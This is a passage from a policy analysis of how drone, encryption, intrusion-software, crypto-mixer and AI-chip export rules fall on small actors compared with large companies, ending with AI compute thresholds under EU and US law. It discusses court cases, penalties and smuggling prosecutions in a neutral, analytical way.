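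Data on what this costs small operators are scarce, but a rough calculation suggests it could cost them far more than Remote ID does. The FAA has assumed that a small drone lasts about three years. Suppose a roof inspector replaces two $2,500 drones on that schedule, and the only suitable American models cost $10,000 each. The inspector pays an extra $15,000 every three years, or $5,000 a year, compared with a single payment of about $100 for two Remote ID broadcast modules. Hobbyists may stop buying drones, since American manufacturers sell mainly to governments and businesses.

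The security argument is serious. Drones film power stations and bridges, and a hostile government might obtain the footage from a manufacturer or disable the drones during a crisis. Even a careful owner can do little about either danger, which is a reason to act on manufacturers. But the restriction applied to drones from every foreign country, including allies, and to models that never go near a power station. It is hard to see why a hobbyist's Japanese or French drone should be treated the same as a Chinese one that a power company uses.

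In June 2026 the FCC lifted its ban on very cheap toy drones, as Werner (2026) reported in *FCC No Longer Fears Chinese Toys, Lifts Ban On Super-Cheap Drones*. But in July it proposed to stop imports and sales of drones it had already approved from nine companies, including XAG, which makes drones for farms. Jonathan Rupprecht, the lawyer who argued Brennan's case, stresses in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) that owners could keep flying the drones they have. Farmers with XAG drones would still have to switch brands when those drones wore out.

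A separate proposal would ban imports and sales of certain foreign drones that the FCC calls "military-grade". The definition includes thermal cameras, which search teams use to find missing people, and lidar, a laser sensor that surveyors use to map land. *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*, from TechRadar, cites the Pilot Institute, a drone training company that analyzed 3,824 public comments. People who write to the FCC are not a random sample, and the company has an interest in cheap drones. However, even Skydio, an American manufacturer that would gain from the ban, did not fully endorse it.

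The 53,000 comments on Remote ID succeeded partly because the FAA had to ask for them before acting and had to analyse the effect on small organisations. The FCC based its December 2025 listing on a national-security finding and did not ask for public comment first. Hobbyists could also offer the FAA a cheaper way to get most of what it wanted, because a radio broadcast identifies a drone about as well as an internet connection does. Opponents of the foreign-drone rules have a harder task, because an add-on module can't change the fact that a drone was made in China. Their most promising alternative is probably a narrower restriction that would keep risky models away from sensitive sites and let independent laboratories clear the rest for sale.

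## Why did encryption export controls give way, and for whom?

In the 1990s, lone programmers and large software companies both wanted the United States to lift its restrictions on encryption exports, whereas hobbyists and delivery companies wanted different things from Remote ID. The government largely gave way in January 2000. The companies had lost far more money and did much of the lobbying. The programmers had few sales to lose but risked prison for putting a program online.

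### A program on the munitions list

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. Banks, human rights groups, armies and drug smugglers all need it. Until the 1970s governments were almost its only serious users, and the State Department kept encryption software on its list of munitions, which also covers missiles and tanks. American intelligence agencies rely on reading foreign messages, and officials feared that good encryption would reach the people they were spying on.

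Anyone exporting a munition needed a State Department licence, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. A company shipping boxed software knew where it was going, but an author who posted a program online did not know who would download it. The Commerce Department took over most encryption licensing at the end of 1996, and its rules treated posting a program online as an export unless the author took adequate precautions to keep people abroad from getting it. Showing the code to a foreign student inside the United States could also count as an export.

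Printed code was mostly exempt, so the same program could be legal to export in a book but classed as a munition on a floppy disk. The government told an engineer, Philip Karn, that his disk was a munition even though it had already cleared a book containing essentially the same code.

### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a software consultant in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he recalled that a Senate bill that year called on manufacturers to build "trap doors" into secure equipment so that the government could read messages. The passage was non-binding, but he wanted Americans to have encryption before it became illegal. According to The Independent, a friend copied PGP to the internet, and it soon spread around the world.

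The US Customs Service investigated Philip Zimmermann for three years. By the time he testified to Congress in October 1993 (*Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*), his lawyer had advised him not to answer questions about the case. In November 1994 customs officers detained him at an airport near Washington and questioned him without a lawyer, although he repeatedly asked for one.

Prosecutors dropped their investigation of Zimmermann on 11 January 1996, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported. They never charged him and gave no reason for stopping. The prosecutor said that the law had not changed and that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first", according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

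A count of convictions or fines would therefore miss this case. Yet Zimmermann had used up his savings writing PGP. *ZLDF Appeal*, a request for donations by his friend Miller, says that Zimmermann's lawyer expected a trial to cost $100,000 to $150,000 before legal fees, or up to $300,000 with them. The trial never happened and several of his lawyers worked for free, so he must have paid much less. But another programmer reading about the case couldn't count on free lawyers.

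### What the courts held about code

Courts hardly ever reviewed licensing officials' decisions. About the only way for a programmer to bring a challenge before a judge was to claim a violation of a constitutional right, as FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) noted, and two academics did so.

Daniel Bernstein was a doctoral student at Berkeley when he wrote Snuffle, an encryption method of fewer than four printed pages. The export rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. Bernstein designed Snuffle to turn a hash function into an encryption system, partly to show that the distinction made no sense. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said he needed one for the program, a set of instructions in English and even his academic paper. They dropped the requirement for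 the paper only after he sued in 1995.

Bernstein won in the district court, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld the ruling by two votes to one. Judge Betty Fletcher wrote in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) that cryptographers use source code, the human-readable form of a program, much as mathematicians use equations. She concluded that source code was therefore a form of expression and that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a requirement to get permission before speaking. American courts seldom allow prior restraints. The court rejected this one because officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and didn't have to defend a refusal in court.

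The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it took no position on object code, the version that a computer runs. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that most people wanted encryption code only for what it did. He considered exporting it conduct rather than speech, but accepted that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work.

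Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) that it wanted the court to reconsider. In September the court agreed to rehear the case with a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the May opinion, which is therefore not binding precedent. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeals court sent the case back to the district court in April 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but in 2003 the district judge who had originally ruled for him held that he no longer had standing to sue.

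Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. Officials told him that four of the five programs he submitted were controlled. He could export the printed chapter of his textbook containing encryption code, but might need a licence to export it electronically. He also worried that he might be unable to admit foreign students to the class, as the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley* recounts.

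Junger lost in the district court but won a partial victory on appeal in April 2000. Chief Judge Boyce Martin held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. He added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it directly. The export rules had just changed, so the court didn't decide whether they met this test and sent the case back for the district court to consider the new rules.

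The ruling in Junger's case is still a precedent, but only in the four states the court covers. Neither man obtained a lasting order against the controls.

### Weak keys and lost sales

The controls were expensive for large companies. From 1992 the government gave quick approval to mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a computer that tests a million keys per second can try all of them in

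2^40 / 10^6 ≈ 1.1 million seconds, or about 13 days

The same computer would need about 2,300 years for a 56-bit key. For a 128-bit key it would need some 10^25 years.

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. In August 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, took eight days to break a message encrypted with the export version. As a compromise, Lotus gave foreign customers of its Notes office software 64-bit keys, but the program attached 24 of those bits to each message in a form that the US National Security Agency could read, leaving the agency only 40 bits to guess. Swedish officials who used Notes were dismayed to learn of this in 1997.

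Foreign customers could buy encryption elsewhere. A coalition of large computer makers predicted in 1995 that the controls would cost American companies up to $60 billion in revenue by 2000. The companies wanted the rules changed, so their figure deserves some suspicion. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government, gave a more cautious estimate of at least a few hundred million dollars a year in lost sales.

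Maintaining two versions of a program is largely a fixed cost, but lost sales grow with a company's foreign business. A company with half its customers abroad could lose a lot of revenue, while Zimmermann had no sales to lose because he had been giving PGP away.

Still, big companies had options that individuals lacked. In 1999 the encryption company RSA began selling strong encryption from Australia, where it had hired two local programmers. Volunteers could also move their work abroad, but less conveniently. Debian, a free operating system, kept its encryption programs on servers outside the United States until 2002, and American volunteers could not safely contribute to them from within the country.

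Companies also feared the officials who decided their applications. A company that needs fifty licences a year has more reason to keep quiet than a professor who needs one. In a passage quoted by Fletcher, the National Research Council reported that vendors believed they had "considerable incentive to suppress any public expression of dissatisfaction".

### From licences to an email

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which regulates commercial exports. This helped companies less than they had hoped. For two years they could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop "key recovery", a system that kept a spare key available to officials with legal authority. The new rules also denied encryption several exceptions that applied to other software, including the one for publicly available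 programs.

Companies kept lobbying, and some of the individuals were now in business. By June 1996 Zimmermann was chairman of a new company, PGP Inc. *Zimmermann's Senate testimony* (1996) supported a bill to relax the controls. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. Two months later the government dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to free most encryption exports.

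The White House announced the main reform in September 1999 and the Commerce Department published it the following January. Companies could sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to nearly every country after a single technical review. Authors could post source code online without a review if they emailed the government a copy of the code or its internet address.

Lobbying and foreign competition probably explain most of the loosening of encryption export controls. Bernstein's case added pressure, but the government still had a reasonable chance of winning the rehearing, and a ruling limited to source code would not have lifted the controls on Netscape's browser. The lawsuits better explain the separate treatment of published source code, which gave academics most of what they had asked for and left the courts with little to decide.

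The controls did keep a lot of foreign traffic readable, even when experts could download PGP, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software and popular products had weak keys. That is a fair argument for controlling Netscape, though it became weaker as online shopping grew and customers needed protection from thieves. It was a poor argument for controlling Snuffle, which couldn't encrypt anything until somebody added a hash function. The weak keys still put users at risk in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted export-grade encryption and that attackers could force connections to use it.

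### What a one-person developer must do now

Encryption is still subject to US export rules, but small developers have few duties left. Suppose a lone developer writes a messaging app, keeps the source code private and sells it worldwide. The developer must first decide whether the rules treat the app as an encryption product. Messaging apps usually count, even if they rely on encryption built into the phone, while a game that only encrypts a player's password may not.

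The developer next checks whether the app is a mass-market product. It must be on sale to the general public, and users must be able to install it without much help but not easily change its encryption. The developer can then self-classify the app, which means assigning it to the right category without asking the government. Until March 2021, the developer also had to send a spreadsheet of products to the Bureau of Industry and Security and the National Security Agency every year. The bureau then dropped this report for most finished consumer products, but makers of some other self-classified products, such as encryption toolkits for programmers, must still file it by 1 February each year.

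If the developer had invented a secret encryption method, the app would need a formal classification request and a 30-day wait. Sales to sanctioned countries such as Iran and North Korea can require separate permission either way. Apple also asks about encryption before it will distribute an app in its store, so many developers first encounter the export rules on Apple's form.

Publishing source code is easier still. Since the 2021 change, only people who post code using non-standard encryption have to send the email. The heaviest duties, including sales reports twice a year, fall mostly on companies that sell powerful network equipment or custom products. These rules are close to proportionate, although a beginner may still spend a day or two working out what they require.

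### Security researchers and intrusion software

Governments made a similar mistake with hacking tools. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty countries that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, which each member controls under its own law. In December 2013 the group added to the lists tools for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", meaning programs that evade a computer's defences to take data or run someone else's commands. It did so because European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments.

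Security researchers use some of the same techniques. When they find a flaw in a product, they often write a small program that exploits it, to convince the manufacturer that the problem is real. The new controls also covered technical knowledge for developing intrusion software, so sending the details to a manufacturer abroad could count as an export.

In May 2015 the Commerce Department proposed to require licences to export these items anywhere except Canada. It received more than 260 comments, nearly all critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. An independent researcher might need only one, but would have to apply without export lawyers while criminals could still exploit the flaw the researcher had found. That year HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's version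 of the controls.

The department abandoned the proposal, and the United States went back to its partners. In 2017 they exempted technical knowledge shared to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. The American rule took effect in March 2022 with a licence exception for most other legitimate security work. It still restricts sales to many foreign governments, which is much closer to the original target. American researchers therefore never worked under the broadest version, which had applied to researchers in the European Union since the end of 2014.

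As with encryption, small actors had powerful companies on their side. They could also describe a narrower rule that would still cover the spyware sellers, much as hobbyists had proposed a cheaper form of Remote ID to the FAA.

### Tornado Cash

It is again in dispute whether programmers are liable for what others do with their programs. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency mixer, which pools users' deposits so that outsiders can't easily trace who withdrew what. Roman Storm, one of its three founders, argued that prosecutors were punishing him for writing code. In September 2024 Judge Katherine Polk Failla refused to dismiss the case. According to Fenwick's *Crypto Litigation and Enforcement* (2024), she found that the First Amendment does not protect what code does. Blockworks' *Judge denies motion to dismiss case against Tornado Cash founder* quoted her as saying she couldn't simply accept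 that he faced trial "merely for writing code".

Coin Center, a cryptocurrency advocacy group that filed a brief for Storm, argues in *The disappointing denial of Tornado dev's motion to dismiss* that this distinction between what code does and what it expresses comes from a 2001 case that later rulings have undermined. The group also complains that 2019 Treasury guidance had led developers to believe they needed to register as money transmitters only if they controlled customers' funds.

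In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business, which carries up to five years in prison. It could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutors want to retry him on both charges, which carry a combined maximum of 40 years. In late August 2026 Failla set the retrial for 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). She had not yet ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. His lawyers have cited a recent Supreme Court decision that an internet provider was not responsible for customers who pirated music.

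Zimmermann gave his program away and said he didn't put it on the internet. By contrast, according to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, Storm and his partners paid for infrastructure, promoted the service and took more than $12 million in profit. Prosecutors say he kept it running when he knew that North Korean hackers were using it. If that account is right, Storm was operating a business, and a conviction would not necessarily threaten someone who only publishes code.

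But many authors do something in between, such as paying for a website or fixing bugs after release. Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025) recommends that developers and operators of mixers and exchanges hire lawyers to find out whether they need a licence. A company can treat that as a routine expense, but a volunteer may prefer to stop maintaining the program.

Storm also alleges a double standard. Court documents show that Chainalysis, which helped the government build its case, earned fees in 2022 by relaying withdrawals for Tornado Cash users. This makes it harder for other developers to tell which kinds of involvement are safe. It doesn't prove that prosecutors favour established firms, because relaying some withdrawals is a smaller role than founding the service.

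### Chips are harder to copy

By the time customs officers questioned Zimmermann, PGP had been spreading for more than three years, and punishing him could not have retrieved any copies. Advanced AI chips can't spread that way. The best American chip designs are also harder for foreign manufacturers to match than American encryption was for foreign programmers, who needed only a textbook and a computer. The complaint that controls only help foreign competitors was persuasive for browsers in 1999, but it is therefore weaker for chips, at least until rivals catch up.

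A published AI model is much more like PGP, because nobody can recall the copies. That would be true even if the United States had not repealed its short-lived controls on AI model weights.

The legal arguments don't transfer well to chips either. Junger's code had some protection because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, but a court is unlikely to see a shipment of chips as expression. A small buyer who can't get a chip licence would need to rely on politics. Chip makers lose sales to export controls, as Netscape did, so they have a reason to lobby for change. But in 2000 the government could free commercial products and hobbyists' code together with little added downside. A chip maker might be satisfied with a system that approves its ten largest customers quickly and leaves everyone else waiting.

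## Who is punished when AI chip controls are broken?

Most of the people US prosecutors have charged with smuggling AI chips ran or worked with small companies, and they risk prison. Large companies in related export cases have paid fines, ranging from well under 1% to about 3% of a year's revenue. This contrast is weak evidence that small actors in general suffer most, because nearly all the small defendants are accused of deliberate smuggling, often with false paperwork or sham buyers. Little can be learned from their cases about how the controls affect an honest start-up, university lab or hobbyist.

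### The cases so far

The United States began restricting exports of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and criminal cases followed slowly. Since President Trump returned to office in January 2025, prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (November 2026).

The table lists convictions first, then unproven charges. It separates guilty pleas from other charges and includes a June 2026 sentence without linking it to an investigation, since any link would be an assumption. Each outcome is the latest reported, and some of the older cases may have progressed since.

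| Defendant | Size of business | Conduct | Value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao Global and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu (Texas) | Shell company | Admitted smuggling Nvidia chips | At least $160 million | Guilty pleas, October 2025 |
| Chinese national living in Southern California | Unclear | Admitted conspiring to export AI chips to China | Tens of millions of dollars | A year and a day in prison, June 2026 |
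| Ting-Wei Sun | Contractor linked to Super Micro, a large server maker | Admitted helping to divert servers to China | About $2.5 billion for the whole alleged scheme | Guilty plea, October 2026; sentencing due September 2027 |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw and Ruei-Tsang Chang | Co-founder and former sales manager of Super Micro | Alleged to have directed the same scheme | As above | Liaw pleaded not guilty; Chang has not appeared in court |
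| Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan | Owner of a New York technology company; head of a large Chinese IT firm's US subsidiary | Alleged to have helped send mislabelled chips to China | No separate figure | Not-guilty pleas |
| Hon Ning Ho and others (the Bitworks case, Florida) | Alleged front company | Alleged to have shipped chips through Thailand and Malaysia | $3.89 million in payments from China | Indictment |
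| Tommy Shad English, Matthew Kelly and Stanley Yi Zheng | Three business partners | Alleged to have ordered 750 servers in a Thai company's name | About $170 million; order never completed | Charges, March 2026 |
| Two officers of ALX Solutions (California) | Three people | Alleged to have exported AI chips to China | Tens of millions of dollars | Charges, August 2025 |
| Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer (California) | Owner-run company | Alleged to have used false paperwork and third countries | More than $300 million | Arrest and indictment, October 2026 |

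The values measure different things. In the Bitworks case, the US Department of Justice counted wire transfers from China. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that prosecutors linked those defendants to 400 older Nvidia chips that reached China, and that the authorities stopped two more shipments. The $170 million was the price of an order that fell through. The $2.5 billion is the value of everything one Southeast Asian company bought from the server maker in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth of those servers went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 (US Department of Justice, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*).

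Hao Global was a tiny company, but it exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips in about eight months, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The Texas public broadcaster KEDT (2025) reported that the local US attorney called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources" and said more than $50 million from China had funded the scheme. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison.

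The only prison term in the table, a year and a day, is much shorter than that. A federal court in California imposed it on 12 June 2026, according to Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026). The defendant appears to be the person whose guilty plea Clough covered in January 2026 in *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (2026). The extra day matters because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only if their sentence is longer than a year.

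ALX Solutions, a three-person company according to PC Gamer, is more typical of the defendants than Super Micro is. But the case involving Super Micro's co-founder is worth more than twice as much as all the others combined. Super Micro itself is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men in that case, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The company has also said that its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

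### What large companies paid

None of these investigations has led to public charges against a large company, so the closest comparisons are export cases involving other technology. In April 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. The law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) is the source for the three later cases. The revenue figures are for each company's last full financial year before the penalty.

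| Company | Product | Penalty | Annual revenue | Penalty as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate (2023) | Hard drives | $300 million | $11.7 billion | 2.6% |
| Cadence (2025) | Chip-design software and hardware | $140 million | $4.6 billion | 3.0% |
| Applied Materials (2026) | Chip-making equipment | $252 million | $28.4 billion | 0.9% |
| Bosch (2026) | Sensors and car software | $36 million | About $100 billion | 0.04% |

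Cadence's penalty equaled about eleven days of its sales, and Applied Materials' equaled about three. The penalties are larger relative to profit, and Cadence's was roughly 13% of a year's net income. Seagate was allowed to pay its penalty over five years, which would do little to help a company with no future income.

These companies did not all make innocent mistakes. Cadence pleaded guilty to exporting without a licence and admitted 61 violations. The bureau found that Cadence had reason to know one customer was an alias for a Chinese military university. Cadence made some exports to a related buyer even after its lawyers had spotted the warning signs and worked to drop the first customer.

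Applied Materials was penalized over a legal error. After the US restricted one of its customers, the company moved some assembly to South Korea. Its compliance staff then used a test from import law to decide whether the finished machines still counted as American. The Bureau of Industry and Security said this was the wrong test and imposed the largest penalty the law allowed, twice the value of the shipments.

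Basing penalties on the value of illegal shipments explains much of the gap between large and small firms. Applied Materials' shipments were worth $126 million, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue, so even a penalty of twice their value was under 1%. The same formula applied to Hao Global's $160 million would give a penalty of $320 million, which a shell company could never pay. The burden is heavier for Hao Global mainly because illegal sales made up much more of its business.

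Large companies also pay most of the penalty money. Gerut reports nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the year to May 2026 for the illegal transfer of semiconductor technology to China. Applied Materials and Cadence account for more than 80% of that total. The Commerce and Justice departments claim an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties over the previous administration, but that is hard to reconcile with the $300 million fine Seagate alone received under that administration. Eighteen times that fine would be $5.4 billion. The penalties on Cadence, Applied Materials and Bosch total $428 million.

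### Why brokers face prison and companies pay fines

Small intermediaries suit smugglers. A new company is cheap to set up and easy to abandon, and few people will notice if its business suddenly changes. An established reseller has more to lose and more employees who might report the smuggling. Prosecutors allege that Ho's group used a fake realty company, and that Kelly drafted a message looking for firms willing to act as a "pass through partner" for Chinese customers. So investigators who paid no attention to size would probably still find many small firms when they traced diverted chips.

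Who is punished also depends on proof of intent. To convict someone under the main export-control statute, prosecutors must show a wilful violation, which usually means the defendant knew the conduct was illegal. The Bureau of Industry and Security can impose a civil fine without proving that. In a group of three, a single chat may show what everyone knew. According to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, Zheng answered Kelly's draft with "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA". In a large company, one employee may know who the customer is while another knows the rule, which makes it harder to show that either broke the law wilfully.

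English signed a certificate stating that the servers were not going to China. If prosecutors prove that he knew otherwise, the certificate will help them show intent. Suppliers' forms can therefore be used as evidence against the buyer, and a small buyer without a lawyer should be careful about signing one.

Companies that report themselves get credit for it. Under the bureau's penalty guidelines, the starting amount for a serious violation can be as high as the legal maximum, but a voluntary disclosure halves that ceiling. If *T* is the value of the shipments and the maximum is 2*T*, then

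ceiling without disclosure = 2*T*

ceiling with disclosure = *T*

Disclosure would have lowered the maximum penalty for Applied Materials' $126 million of shipments from $252 million to $126 million. The guidelines also give credit for cooperation and for an effective compliance programme. The Justice Department has a similar policy for national-security cases. Under the policy as revised in 2024, there is a presumption that the department won't prosecute or fine a company that discloses a violation promptly, cooperates fully and fixes the problem, unless there are aggravating factors such as senior managers' involvement.

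Bosch benefited from such a policy. Miller & Chevalier report that the Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the company's disclosure, cooperation and repairs to its compliance system. Bosch still paid the civil penalty.

A small firm can disclose too, but it must first realise that it has broken a rule. Bosch missed a rule that covers some foreign-made goods produced with American technology, and the bureau said Bosch's US export team lacked sufficient expertise and resources. A ten-person exporter could easily miss the rule too, and would be less likely to find the mistake before an investigator did. Disclosure credit probably favours large firms among exporters who make honest mistakes. But it can hardly explain the treatment of someone accused of forging documents, who would have to confess to the whole scheme to earn it.

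Fines also deter people only if they can pay. Suppose a broker expects to make $2 million from an illegal deal, has a one-in-four chance of being caught and owns $100,000. If the broker could pay it, a $10 million fine would have an expected cost of $2.5 million, which should deter the deal. But if the broker has already moved the profit abroad, the government can collect only $100,000, and the expected cost falls to $25,000. Prison does not depend on the defendant's assets, so prosecutors have a good reason to seek it against people like Hsu. The bureau can reduce or postpone a civil fine for a firm that can't afford it, which should help a small exporter who made an honest mistake.

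### Does the pattern show unfairness?

The Cadence case gives some support to the view that the system is unfair. Cadence admitted dozens of violations and kept operating, while Hsu, who also pleaded guilty, faced years in prison. A company can't go to prison, and its shareholders, rather than the employees responsible, bear most of a fine. If prosecutors seldom charge those employees, a manager at a large firm has less to fear than a broker who does the same thing alone.

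The Super Micro case weakens this argument, because prosecutors charged a co-founder who sat on the company's board. Yuan also ran the American subsidiary of a large Chinese company, so working for a big firm does not guarantee protection from charges. The accusations also differ from those in the large-company cases. Prosecutors say that workers directed by Gong replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called Sandkyan, and that Lui used false paperwork to get servers to China. Gong and Yuan have pleaded not guilty, The Wire China reported, and the charges against Lui are unproven. If true, the allegations describe more deliberate conduct than applying the wrong legal test to a machine assembled in South Korea.

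A change in government policy strengthens the critics' argument. On the same day in December 2025, prosecutors announced the Hao Global pleas and the government said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s, according to The Wire China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing licence applications for some advanced chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Nvidia and its large customers can use this process much more easily than a small broker can.

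Even so, the change doesn't excuse the smuggling. A licence lets officials see the buyer and set conditions on security and testing, and false shipping papers prevent both. But the change does suggest that the harm from an H200 reaching China was less certain than prosecutors implied, which would be a reasonable argument for a shorter sentence.

Testing whether enforcement falls disproportionately on small firms would require comparing large and small firms that did similar things, and these cases include no such pair. The rate of punishment is also unknown, because nobody has published how many small firms handle controlled chips or how many break the rules. If small intermediaries carried out 90% of the smuggling and made up 80% of the defendants, prosecutors would, if anything, be treating them leniently.

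The cases are even weaker evidence about honest small users. None of the defendants is a hobbyist who sold a graphics card abroad or a university lab that misread a licence exception. That is mildly reassuring, since prosecutors looking for easy convictions would have had plenty of such people to choose from. When exporters reported their own minor violations, the bureau also generally closed the case with a warning letter or no action. But a list of prosecutions omits people like Phil Zimmermann, whom officials investigated for years and never charged.

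Honest mistakes may attract more attention as enforcement expands. Congress gave the bureau an extra $44 million for the 2026 financial year, and the bureau has asked for $215 million more for 2027, enough to more than double its enforcement team. A lawyer quoted by Gerut expects many cases to take years to surface, so the first few may not be typical.

### Megaspeed and suppliers' checks

Suppliers are supposed to prevent diversion, and inquiries into Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, have drawn attention to how well Nvidia does this. According to the Commerce and Justice departments, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

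No charges had become public by 1 December 2026, according to the Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling soon after investigators asked for its records, but the established dates don't show what it knew before then or whether stricter checks would have found anything wrong. More generally, US officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, according to Dent's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (2026). Nvidia told Gerut that its checks had led to prosecutions and that it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

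Suppliers' checks can work. When English asked the server maker to add Zheng and Kelly to an email about a compliance review, the company noticed that Zheng's business was in China and thought it odd that the email included nobody from the Thai buyer. The chip maker then tried and failed to verify the buyer in Thailand. The deal collapsed even though English had already paid more than $20 million.

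These checks can also hurt small buyers who have nothing to hide. In one message, Kelly told English that a supplier wanted details of his company's customers and revenue, and mentioned a large reseller with a good website and published earnings. English allegedly replied that he had faked such material weeks before. An honest start-up may have no customers, no revenue and only a one-page website, so it could look worse on paper than a smuggler who fakes these details. If suppliers respond to the Megaspeed inquiries by asking for more documents, they may lose more honest small customers than smugglers.

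A hardware inspection is harder to fake, though not impossible. Prosecutors allege that the group diverting Super Micro's servers set up thousands of non-working replicas to fool the manufacturer's compliance team. They also allege that Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto some of the replicas before a government inspection. Trying to turn the servers on would have exposed the switch, but an inspector who only read the stickers could have missed it.

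## Whom do today's compute rules reach?

Compute rules place few direct duties on small actors in the United States and Europe. Laws on AI developers mostly apply to training runs far larger than a hobbyist or university lab could afford. US export rules are harder on small buyers in some other countries. Since 19 November 2026, a local company or university in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil has generally needed a US licence to import even one advanced data-centre chip, while an American company in the same country has not.

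### Laws on developers

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video. Whoever puts such a model on the EU market must document it, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release the model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties.

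The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and the open-source relief no longer applies to it. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A company that adapts someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most small developers avoid these duties because they usually adapt existing models with a tiny fraction of that amount.

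The act also gives relief to small firms, which in EU law have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover. For most violations, the maximum fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, but for small firms it is whichever is lower. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending much of this relief to companies with fewer than 750 employees.

But the act as adopted in 2024 leaves this protection out of its separate article on general-purpose models, where the maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a start-up with €2 million in turnover, 3% is only €60,000, so the maximum is €15 million, or seven and a half years of revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and is unlikely to impose one near the maximum, but a cautious founder may still worry.

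American state laws apply only above a much higher compute threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. All must publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

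New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same compute threshold and a $500 million revenue test. Developers above both must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028.

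### How far small actors are from the thresholds

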